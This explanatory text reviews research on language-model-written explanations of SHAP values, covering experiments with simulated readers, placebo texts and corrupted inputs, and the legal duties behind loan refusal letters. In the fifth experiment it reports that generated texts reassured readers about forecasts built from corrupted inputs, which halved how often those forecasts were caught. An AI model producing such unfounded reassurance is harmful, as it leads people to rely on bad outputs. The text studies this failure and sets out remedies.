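In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested the two outcomes that Truss and colleagues left out. They reused the house near Paris from their earlier study, whose texts had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for quality, and tested whether texts this good help readers do anything. No people took part. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the texts and again simulated the readers, who were meant to have a limited background in statistics.

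An XGBoost model predicted the next week's electricity consumption from the totals for the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 test weeks, both language models wrote an explanation of up to 200 words from the prediction, these inputs, their SHAP values and the XGBoost model's average error. Five experiments, with 2,730 judgments in all, compared readers who had such a text with readers who had only the data it was written from.

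The first four experiments found no significant gain in accuracy. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the score a reader would get by always giving the most common correct answer.

| Task | Data only | Data and text | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess how far the forecast was off, in four ranges | 41.7% | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| The same task, with another week's text as a control | 45.0% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
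| Change three inputs and predict whether the forecast rises, falls or stays about the same | 53.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Study five solved examples, with or without texts, then guess the error for a new week | 36.4% | 40.5% | 45.5% |

In three of the four experiments, the judges did worse than someone who always answered "between 5% and 15%". SHAP values contain no information about how far the forecast will be from the truth, and a text that restates them can hardly add it. The judges therefore had almost no chance of doing well on these three tasks with or without the text, which changes how the null results should be interpreted. In the loan example, the equivalent task would be to work out from the SHAP table whether this applicant will default.

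The experiment with changed inputs is the fairest test because the judges had to predict what the model would do. For each week, the researchers altered the three features with the largest SHAP values, for example by raising or lowering a past week's consumption by 25%, and ran the forecasting model again. The judges did better than a constant answer would have, and slightly better with the text than without it. The difference the text made may be due to chance, but the interval around it is so wide that the result is as compatible with a useful benefit as with none. If a judge without the text had a 50% chance of being right about a week, that chance could be anywhere from 44% to 70% with the text.

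Lukassen and colleagues also calculated the probability that each effect was too small to matter, meaning within roughly five percentage points either way. They needed a probability of 95% to claim that the texts made no practical difference, and none was above 45%. They did not detect a benefit, but their study could have missed a moderate one.

One small sign in the texts' favour was that the judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy when they had the text. With it, they predicted the changed forecast correctly 24% of the time when their confidence was 3 out of 5, 63% at 4 and 71% at 5. Without it, the figures were 41%, 56% and 56%.

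### The text from another week

In the second experiment, every judge had the correct inputs, SHAP values and error statistics for a given week. Some also had the text written for that week. Others had a placebo as the control, a text in the same form that was written for a different week and explained a different forecast.

| What the judges had | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
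| Data only | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Data and the right text | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Data and another week's text | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The wrong text raised confidence about two-thirds as much as the right one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence comes from the presence of a text rather than its content. This fits the earlier finding that participants felt they understood a page they had hardly had time to read.

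The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, though. The rise in confidence with the right text was statistically significant and the rise with the wrong text narrowly missed significance, but this does not show that the two are equal. All of these changes were also tiny, at a seventh of a point or less. The first experiment also compared data alone with data plus the right text, and confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not significant. Most of the increase in confidence in that experiment came from the data, since judges with neither SHAP values nor error statistics averaged 3.33.

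The placebo clearly shows that the judges made little use of the text's content. A careful reader should have noticed that the placebo text described other numbers and ignored it, or perhaps become suspicious. The judges' answers and confidence were much the same with the placebo as with the real explanation. This control would be easy to add to a study with people, and it would have made Truss and colleagues' design far more informative.

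### A faithful text about a corrupted input

The fifth experiment produced the one clear effect on accuracy, and it was harmful. The researchers wanted to know whether a text helps a reader notice that a forecast can't be trusted. They built the test in steps:

1. They took the 60 test weeks and replaced the consumption of the previous seven weeks with values that made no sense for the season. In the cold months, the most recent week was set near 51 kilowatt-hours, well below anything in the records. In the warm months, it was set near 328, well above.
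2. They ran the forecasting model on these corrupted inputs. It has no way of objecting, so it produced a forecast.
3. They computed SHAP values for that forecast. These were correct, in that they showed how the model had got from the corrupted inputs to its output.
4. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote new texts from these SHAP values.
5. The judges had to say whether each forecast, ordinary or corrupted, was reliable. All of them had the inputs, the SHAP values and the error statistics, and some also had the text.

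| | Ordinary forecasts called reliable | Corrupted forecasts called unreliable | DeepSeek-R1 only | GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the text | 95.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% |
| With the text | 98.3% | 15.0% | 29.2% | 0.8% |

The last two columns show the results for corrupted forecasts separately for each judge. Most of the drop comes from DeepSeek-R1, because GPT-4o rated nearly every forecast trustworthy from the start, so its score was already low.

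In terms of the formula above, the text made the judges more likely to accept both good and bad forecasts. The share they called reliable rose by 3 percentage points for good forecasts and 15 points for bad ones. If half of all forecasts were corrupted, the judges' accuracy would fall from 62.5% to about 57%. If corrupted inputs were very rare, the text would slightly improve their accuracy, so a test on typical cases would make it look helpful.

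No check described so far would catch this problem, because the fault is in the input. The text is meant to match the SHAP values, and the SHAP values match the model. A bank could have the same problem if someone applied for a 120-month loan when no loan in the training data had run longer than 72 months. The credit model would still return an estimate, the SHAP table would attribute a large share of it to the loan's length, and the applicant would get an accurate, calmly worded letter explaining this.

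Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the texts rationalised the corrupted forecasts, making strange attributions sound sensible. They were surprised that the texts didn't mention a near-empty January, since language models contain a good deal of information about winter heating. But their prompt suggests a simpler cause. They instructed the text generator to explain how much confidence the reader could place in the forecast, and the only evidence they gave it for this was the forecasting model's average performance on ordinary weeks. One published text for an ordinary week ends with "You can reasonably trust the prediction" and recommends a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours, but the forecast was off by 33. If the texts for corrupted weeks ended in the same way, the judges may simply have followed the advice. That would still be a serious fault in the system, but a developer could fix it by changing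 the prompt.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to people. Lukassen and colleagues think the gap between quality and usefulness may be larger for human readers, who are more easily swayed by fluent writing. It could also be smaller, because someone who pays the electricity bill might see at once that the numbers are absurd. GPT-4o flagged only 3 of 60 corrupted forecasts when given no text, so it is a poor model of an alert reader. The experiment used one house and one rather crude kind of corruption.

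### What people do with the texts

Few studies have measured the decisions people make when given texts written from SHAP values or similar sources. The XAIstories surveys and the tests of GPT-3.5's texts about word heatmaps gave mixed results on whether readers could answer questions about a model. Neither study let readers act on the model's output and then checked whether they were right to do so.

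The closest study is *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025), which compared a dashboard of standard explanations with an interface where people could ask for the same kinds of explanation in conversation. The conversational version gave users a better understanding of the AI system and more trust in it. But users of both versions relied on the system too much, and conversation powered by a large language model made this worse. He and Aishwarya suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of having understood a mechanism in more detail than one has. A developer who measured only understanding would have chosen the version that made people rely on the system even more when they shouldn't.

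Marusich and Kozuch Dhooghe found the same pattern in a large experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They gave people AI predictions with narratives of varying persuasiveness written by a language model. The narratives did not meaningfully improve people's decisions compared with the prediction alone, and the researchers note that explanations based on feature importance usually do no better. There was evidence that people relied on the AI more when they had a narrative, whether the AI was right or wrong. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive narratives also seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

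Some results are more favourable. Truss and colleagues cite a 2026 radiology study by Spitzer and colleagues in which a language model's step-by-step explanations improved diagnosis compared with its standard output. They also cite experiments in which heatmaps improved the work of factory inspectors and doctors. A radiologist can compare an explanation with the scan, and an inspector can look at the part of the board that the heatmap marks, but the loan officer has no such object to look at. Explanations may improve decisions mainly when readers can check them against something, but these studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

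An inaccurate text can do harm even when the prediction is right. Truss and colleagues report that Morrison and colleagues found that people who received correct advice with incorrect explanations learned faulty reasoning and kept it after they stopped working with the AI. A loan officer who reads in fifty inaccurate letters that a "critical" credit history raised the risk will come to believe it and apply that belief to applicants the model never sees.

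### When a language model defends its own answer

Research on language models that explain their own answers is further along. Their explanations aren't written from a separate source explanation, so the results don't carry over directly, but the readers are in a similar position. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recruited people who had finished school and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which they could follow but were unlikely to solve. Each person saw eight problems with answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The participants were split into five groups of 25, each with a different kind of explanation.

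The published figures imply these rates of acceptance.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

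Palod and colleagues' results are more favorable to the usual explanations than their conclusion, which is that these explanations persuade readers without informing them and that only arguments for and against an answer improve readers' judgment. A one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by much more. People who read the full reasoning made as many correct judgments as people who read both sides.

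They measure false trust as the share of wrong answers among all the answers a reader accepted. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation and lowest, at 40.9%, for those who saw both sides. The evidence for showing both sides is in the third column of the table, where it was the only format that clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 53% to 47% comes to around six answers. The idea is promising but needs a larger trial.

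### Helping readers notice errors

A separate warning for unusual inputs is the most promising remedy for the failure in the fifth experiment. Lukassen and colleagues propose comparing each input with the training data and showing the result before the text, so that fluent prose can't obscure it. They didn't test this, but according to their code, every corrupted week in their example contains at least one total that is lower or higher than any in the records used to build the test. A program that checked for such totals would have caught all 60 corrupted weeks, while the best judge without a text caught 55%.

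Real cases are less obvious, and a stricter check soon raises too many alarms. Suppose the bank flags any value outside the middle 98% of its training data. If all 17 features were numerical and independent, the share of perfectly ordinary applicants with at least one flag would be

$$1 - 0.98^{17} \approx 0.29$$

Officers who see a warning on 29% of files will learn to ignore it. The check also misses strange combinations of values that are each normal, such as a large loan to someone with a small income. The bank would have to tune the check on past cases and probably reserve the warning for values far outside the usual range. The bank should also give the warning to the text generator, with an instruction to mention it, and stop asking the generator to judge reliability, since it has no evidence for doing so.

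Showing the SHAP table beside the text lets a reader see when a letter has reversed a sign, but it offers little protection against a bad prediction. All the judges in Lukassen and colleagues' last experiment had the SHAP values next to the text, and the text still halved their detection rate.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a large, preregistered experiment on how people use a language model's answers. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. The questions were about general knowledge, so a source gave evidence about whether the answer was true, whereas a SHAP table gives evidence only about how the model arrived at its answer. For the loan officer, the equivalent of a source would be the applicant's bank statement.

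The remaining option is to make readers think about the case themselves. In research on visual explanations, designers have tried "cognitive forcing", for example by having people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. The officer would read the application, write down an estimate of the risk and only then see 56% and the letter. Lukassen and colleagues think such measures are more promising than polishing the text further, though nobody has yet shown that they work with texts written from SHAP values. They also take time, and a busy officer may start entering arbitrary numbers to reach the next screen.

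Arguments for and against the estimate should give reasons to believe or doubt it, but the SHAP table lists only what raised and lowered it. A reason for doubt might be that the model is wrong about one applicant in four, or that few people in the training data asked for such long loans, and the table contains neither fact. The bank would have to put such facts into the prompt, because a text generator told to argue against the estimate without them will fall back on general knowledge about loans.

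The applicant can check whether the values in the letter are correct, which nobody at the bank can do. Suppose a software fault had recorded every account as holding between 0 and 200 marks. This is an ordinary value, so no warning would appear and the officer would have no reason to doubt it. An applicant with 5,000 marks would spot the mistake immediately, provided the letter gives the value instead of just mentioning "your account balance". This is a good reason to keep the values in the letter, even if they make it less pleasant to read, and to ask the applicant to confirm them.

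## What the law asks of a written reason

A bank that refuses a loan often has a legal duty to tell the applicant why. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions made entirely by software, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that extends to some decisions people make with the help of AI. In the United States, the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A letter written by a language model could meet these requirements if it is accurate and includes the required information, though none of the laws mentions SHAP or requires a bank to use a language model.

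The short letter about the refused loan gives the estimate and the limit, then lists what raised and lowered the estimate. How well this works as a written reason depends on the law.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. Its recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this information must include.

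A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what else she was entitled to know.

The Austrian court's expert had proposed giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

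The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and put her in a position to contest the decision. The Court added that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

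A SHAP table alone would probably fail this test for most applicants, since few people can read one. The letter does better and mentions all four items that the invented model uses, although a letter covering only three of a real model's 17 features would leave the applicant unaware of the other 14. The letter doesn't tell the applicant what would have changed the result. The bank can't work this out from the table, which doesn't show the interaction between duration and balance, so it has to run the model again with, for example, a 24-month term.

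The Court did not consider SHAP, and it isn't obvious that SHAP values describe a procedure "actually applied". They are calculated by running the model with some of the applicant's data missing, and those runs were not part of the original decision. A statement of what happens when an input is changed avoids this difficulty because it describes what the bank's own model does.

A bank can't refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access in such cases.

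The judgment doesn't explicitly give applicants a right to the information they would need to verify the explanation independently. The GDPR separately entitles them to their own data, so they can check the balance the bank recorded, but they have no practical way to check whether that balance raised the estimate by 15 points.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, so it may not apply if a loan officer really makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in this respect. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's copy of the current text, gives the right to anyone affected by a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental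 rights.

The systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except the ones for critical infrastructure. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The bank must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

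The legal requirement concerns the bank's decision as well as the model's output. The letter says that the bank compared an estimate with a limit, but not whether an officer reviewed the case or could have overruled the model. A separate rule, such as a minimum time in a job, could also be a main element of the decision, and a letter written only from the SHAP table would omit it.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that the article matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must also let people challenge decisions effectively, although Article 86 doesn't mention challenges.

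It is hard to tell whether the right applies yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86, which grants the right, is in Chapter IX, and the amended list of dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not delay it. Read literally, the right has therefore applied since August.

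But Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in the part postponed until December 2027, and the amended dates don't settle whether Article 86 can apply before then. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until that date, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that this list already exists.

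The 2026 regulation also confirms a grace period for systems that were on the market or in use before the relevant date, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The recital on the grace period is mostly about companies that supply AI systems, so it's uncertain whether a bank could use it to refuse an explanation. None of this affects an applicant whose refusal was fully automated, because the GDPR right already applies.

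### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons. Writing that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The letter for the refused loan gives both principal reasons, the 48-month term and the account balance.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on how this duty applies to complicated models. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. Lawyers writing on JD Supra concluded that lenders must understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, even when another company supplies the model. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said lenders could not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when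 the listed reasons were not accurate or specific.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), so the withdrawal alone is weak evidence that the bureau had changed its mind about these two.

The duty remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the bureau views guidance as generally non-binding and creating no substantive rights, and that it is cutting back on enforcement. The NCLC explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

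A checklist can lead to a plausible but false reason. If a form has a box for poor credit history but none for the length of the loan, a clerk might tick the credit history box when the loan's length was the actual reason. A language model might make a similar mistake by blaming the "critical" history.

A bank also has to check the sign of each value when it picks the principal reasons from a SHAP table. If it took the three largest values regardless of sign, it would include savings, which lowered the estimate. Ranking errors matter most when they change which reasons the letter includes. If a letter gives two reasons, swapping duration and balance still gives the applicant the right pair, but putting savings ahead of balance replaces a real reason with a false one.

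Sometimes the table has no candidates at all, as with the applicant whose features all lowered the estimate but left it just above a limit of 25%. The bank would still owe the applicant a reason. One solution is to calculate the SHAP values relative to approved applicants instead of all applicants. If the bank decides only by the estimate, the average for approved applicants must be below 25%, so the values for a refused applicant must add up to more than zero:

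$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \bar f_{\text{approved}} > 0$$

At least one feature must then have a positive value, which guarantees a candidate. The choice of comparison group affects which feature that is, so the bank should record its choice.

The table below compares the short letter with the three duties.

| Duty | What the letter provides | What the bank may need to add |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The data used, and which items helped or hurt | The recorded values, and a change that would have altered the result |
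| Article 86 | The estimate and the limit | Whether a person reviewed the case, and any other rules that mattered |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The two principal reasons from the model | Any principal reason that came from outside the model |

### What supervisors could require

Banking supervisors want to know whether a bank understands and controls its models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), discusses how supervisors could approach this. The views in it are the researchers' own and not necessarily those of the BIS.

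They list the well-known weaknesses of techniques such as SHAP and LIME, including inaccuracy and instability, and add that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

They suggest that supervisors set stricter standards for riskier uses and consider requiring several explanation techniques, since one may not be informative enough. A bank could also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by showing how much better it performs.

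Their most controversial proposal would let banks use models that fall somewhat short of these standards if the models perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shutdown of the model in extreme situations. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the exemption to certain types of exposure or set a stricter minimum for the calculated risk.

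Such an exemption might make sense for managing the bank's own risks, but it wouldn't remove the bank's duties to its customers. The Court of Justice has already rejected complexity as an excuse. A bank could therefore have its supervisor's permission to use a model and still be unable to write a lawful refusal letter.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also repeat insurance supervisors' example of how SHAP could explain a premium to a customer. The example attributes 40% of the impact to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. It is easy to read but doesn't show which factors raised the premium. A loan letter in the same style would list duration at 45%, balance at 34%, savings at 11% and credit history at 9%, and most applicants would assume that all four had counted against them.

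### Clear letters with false reasons

A clear explanation can be far from the truth, as the information CK received shows. Anyone can understand "equal weighting", but according to the Austrian court, the information suggested that CK had good credit when the actual assessment had found the opposite. The Court of Justice held that the company's duty includes explaining such a difference, if it is established.

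A language model makes it easy to meet the requirement for plain, concise language, but a reversed sign can still lead the applicant to dispute the wrong record. Suppose the letter says that the "critical" credit history raised the estimate, when it actually lowered it. The applicant spends weeks disputing the entry and persuades the bank to delete it. In the invented model, the deletion raises the estimate from 56% to 60%. Meanwhile, the applicant has no reason to question the recorded balance, where correcting a mistake might have changed the decision.

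The letter would also fail the legal tests. It would fail under US law because its stated reason would be false, and under the GDPR because it would misdescribe how the bank used the applicant's data. Groups that face such errors more often than others also have a worse chance of contesting a decision successfully.

Cautious wording can't fix an incorrect reason. "Your credit history may have played a role" is harder to prove wrong, but it gives the applicant nothing specific to contest. A correct template would serve the applicant better than a fluent letter that misstates whether a factor helped or hurt the application.

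### Records for an audit

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want banks' documentation to let supervisors assess why a model made specific predictions. None of the legal texts or papers above prescribes a list of records to keep for text explanations, so the following list is a proposal based on the ways such letters go wrong.

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The application data and the exact version of the credit model | Whether the model really produces 56% for this applicant |
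| The SHAP table, with the comparison group and other settings | Whether a new calculation gives the same values |
| The full prompt and the version of the text generator | Whether the generator received the right facts, and which claims have no basis in the prompt |
| All drafts and the letter as sent | Whether an error came from the first draft or a later correction |
| The results of each check, including what the program extracted from the text | Whether the check missed an error or someone ignored a warning |
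| The other rules applied, and any decision by an officer | Whether the model's estimate was the real basis for the refusal |
| The results of running the model on changed inputs | Whether the advice in the letter would have worked |

Suppose an applicant complains that the letter cites credit history as a reason against them. The auditor reruns the credit model, recalculates the SHAP values and gets −0.04 for credit history. If the stored table shows +0.04, the mistake was in the table and the letter repeated it accurately. If the table and the prompt both show −0.04, the text generator reversed the sign. The auditor can then use the extracted data to tell whether the checking program misread the sentence or the bank sent the letter despite a warning.

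The bank has to keep the letter itself, because running the language model again may not reproduce it.

An auditor can also estimate how often letters contain reversed signs by checking a random sample against recalculated tables. If 1% of all letters had at least one, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

Finding no false reasons in a sample of 300 letters would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, provided the auditor's comparison is reliable. A bank that sends 10,000 refusals a year could still be giving nearly 100 people a false reason, so it also needs a way for applicants to question their letters.
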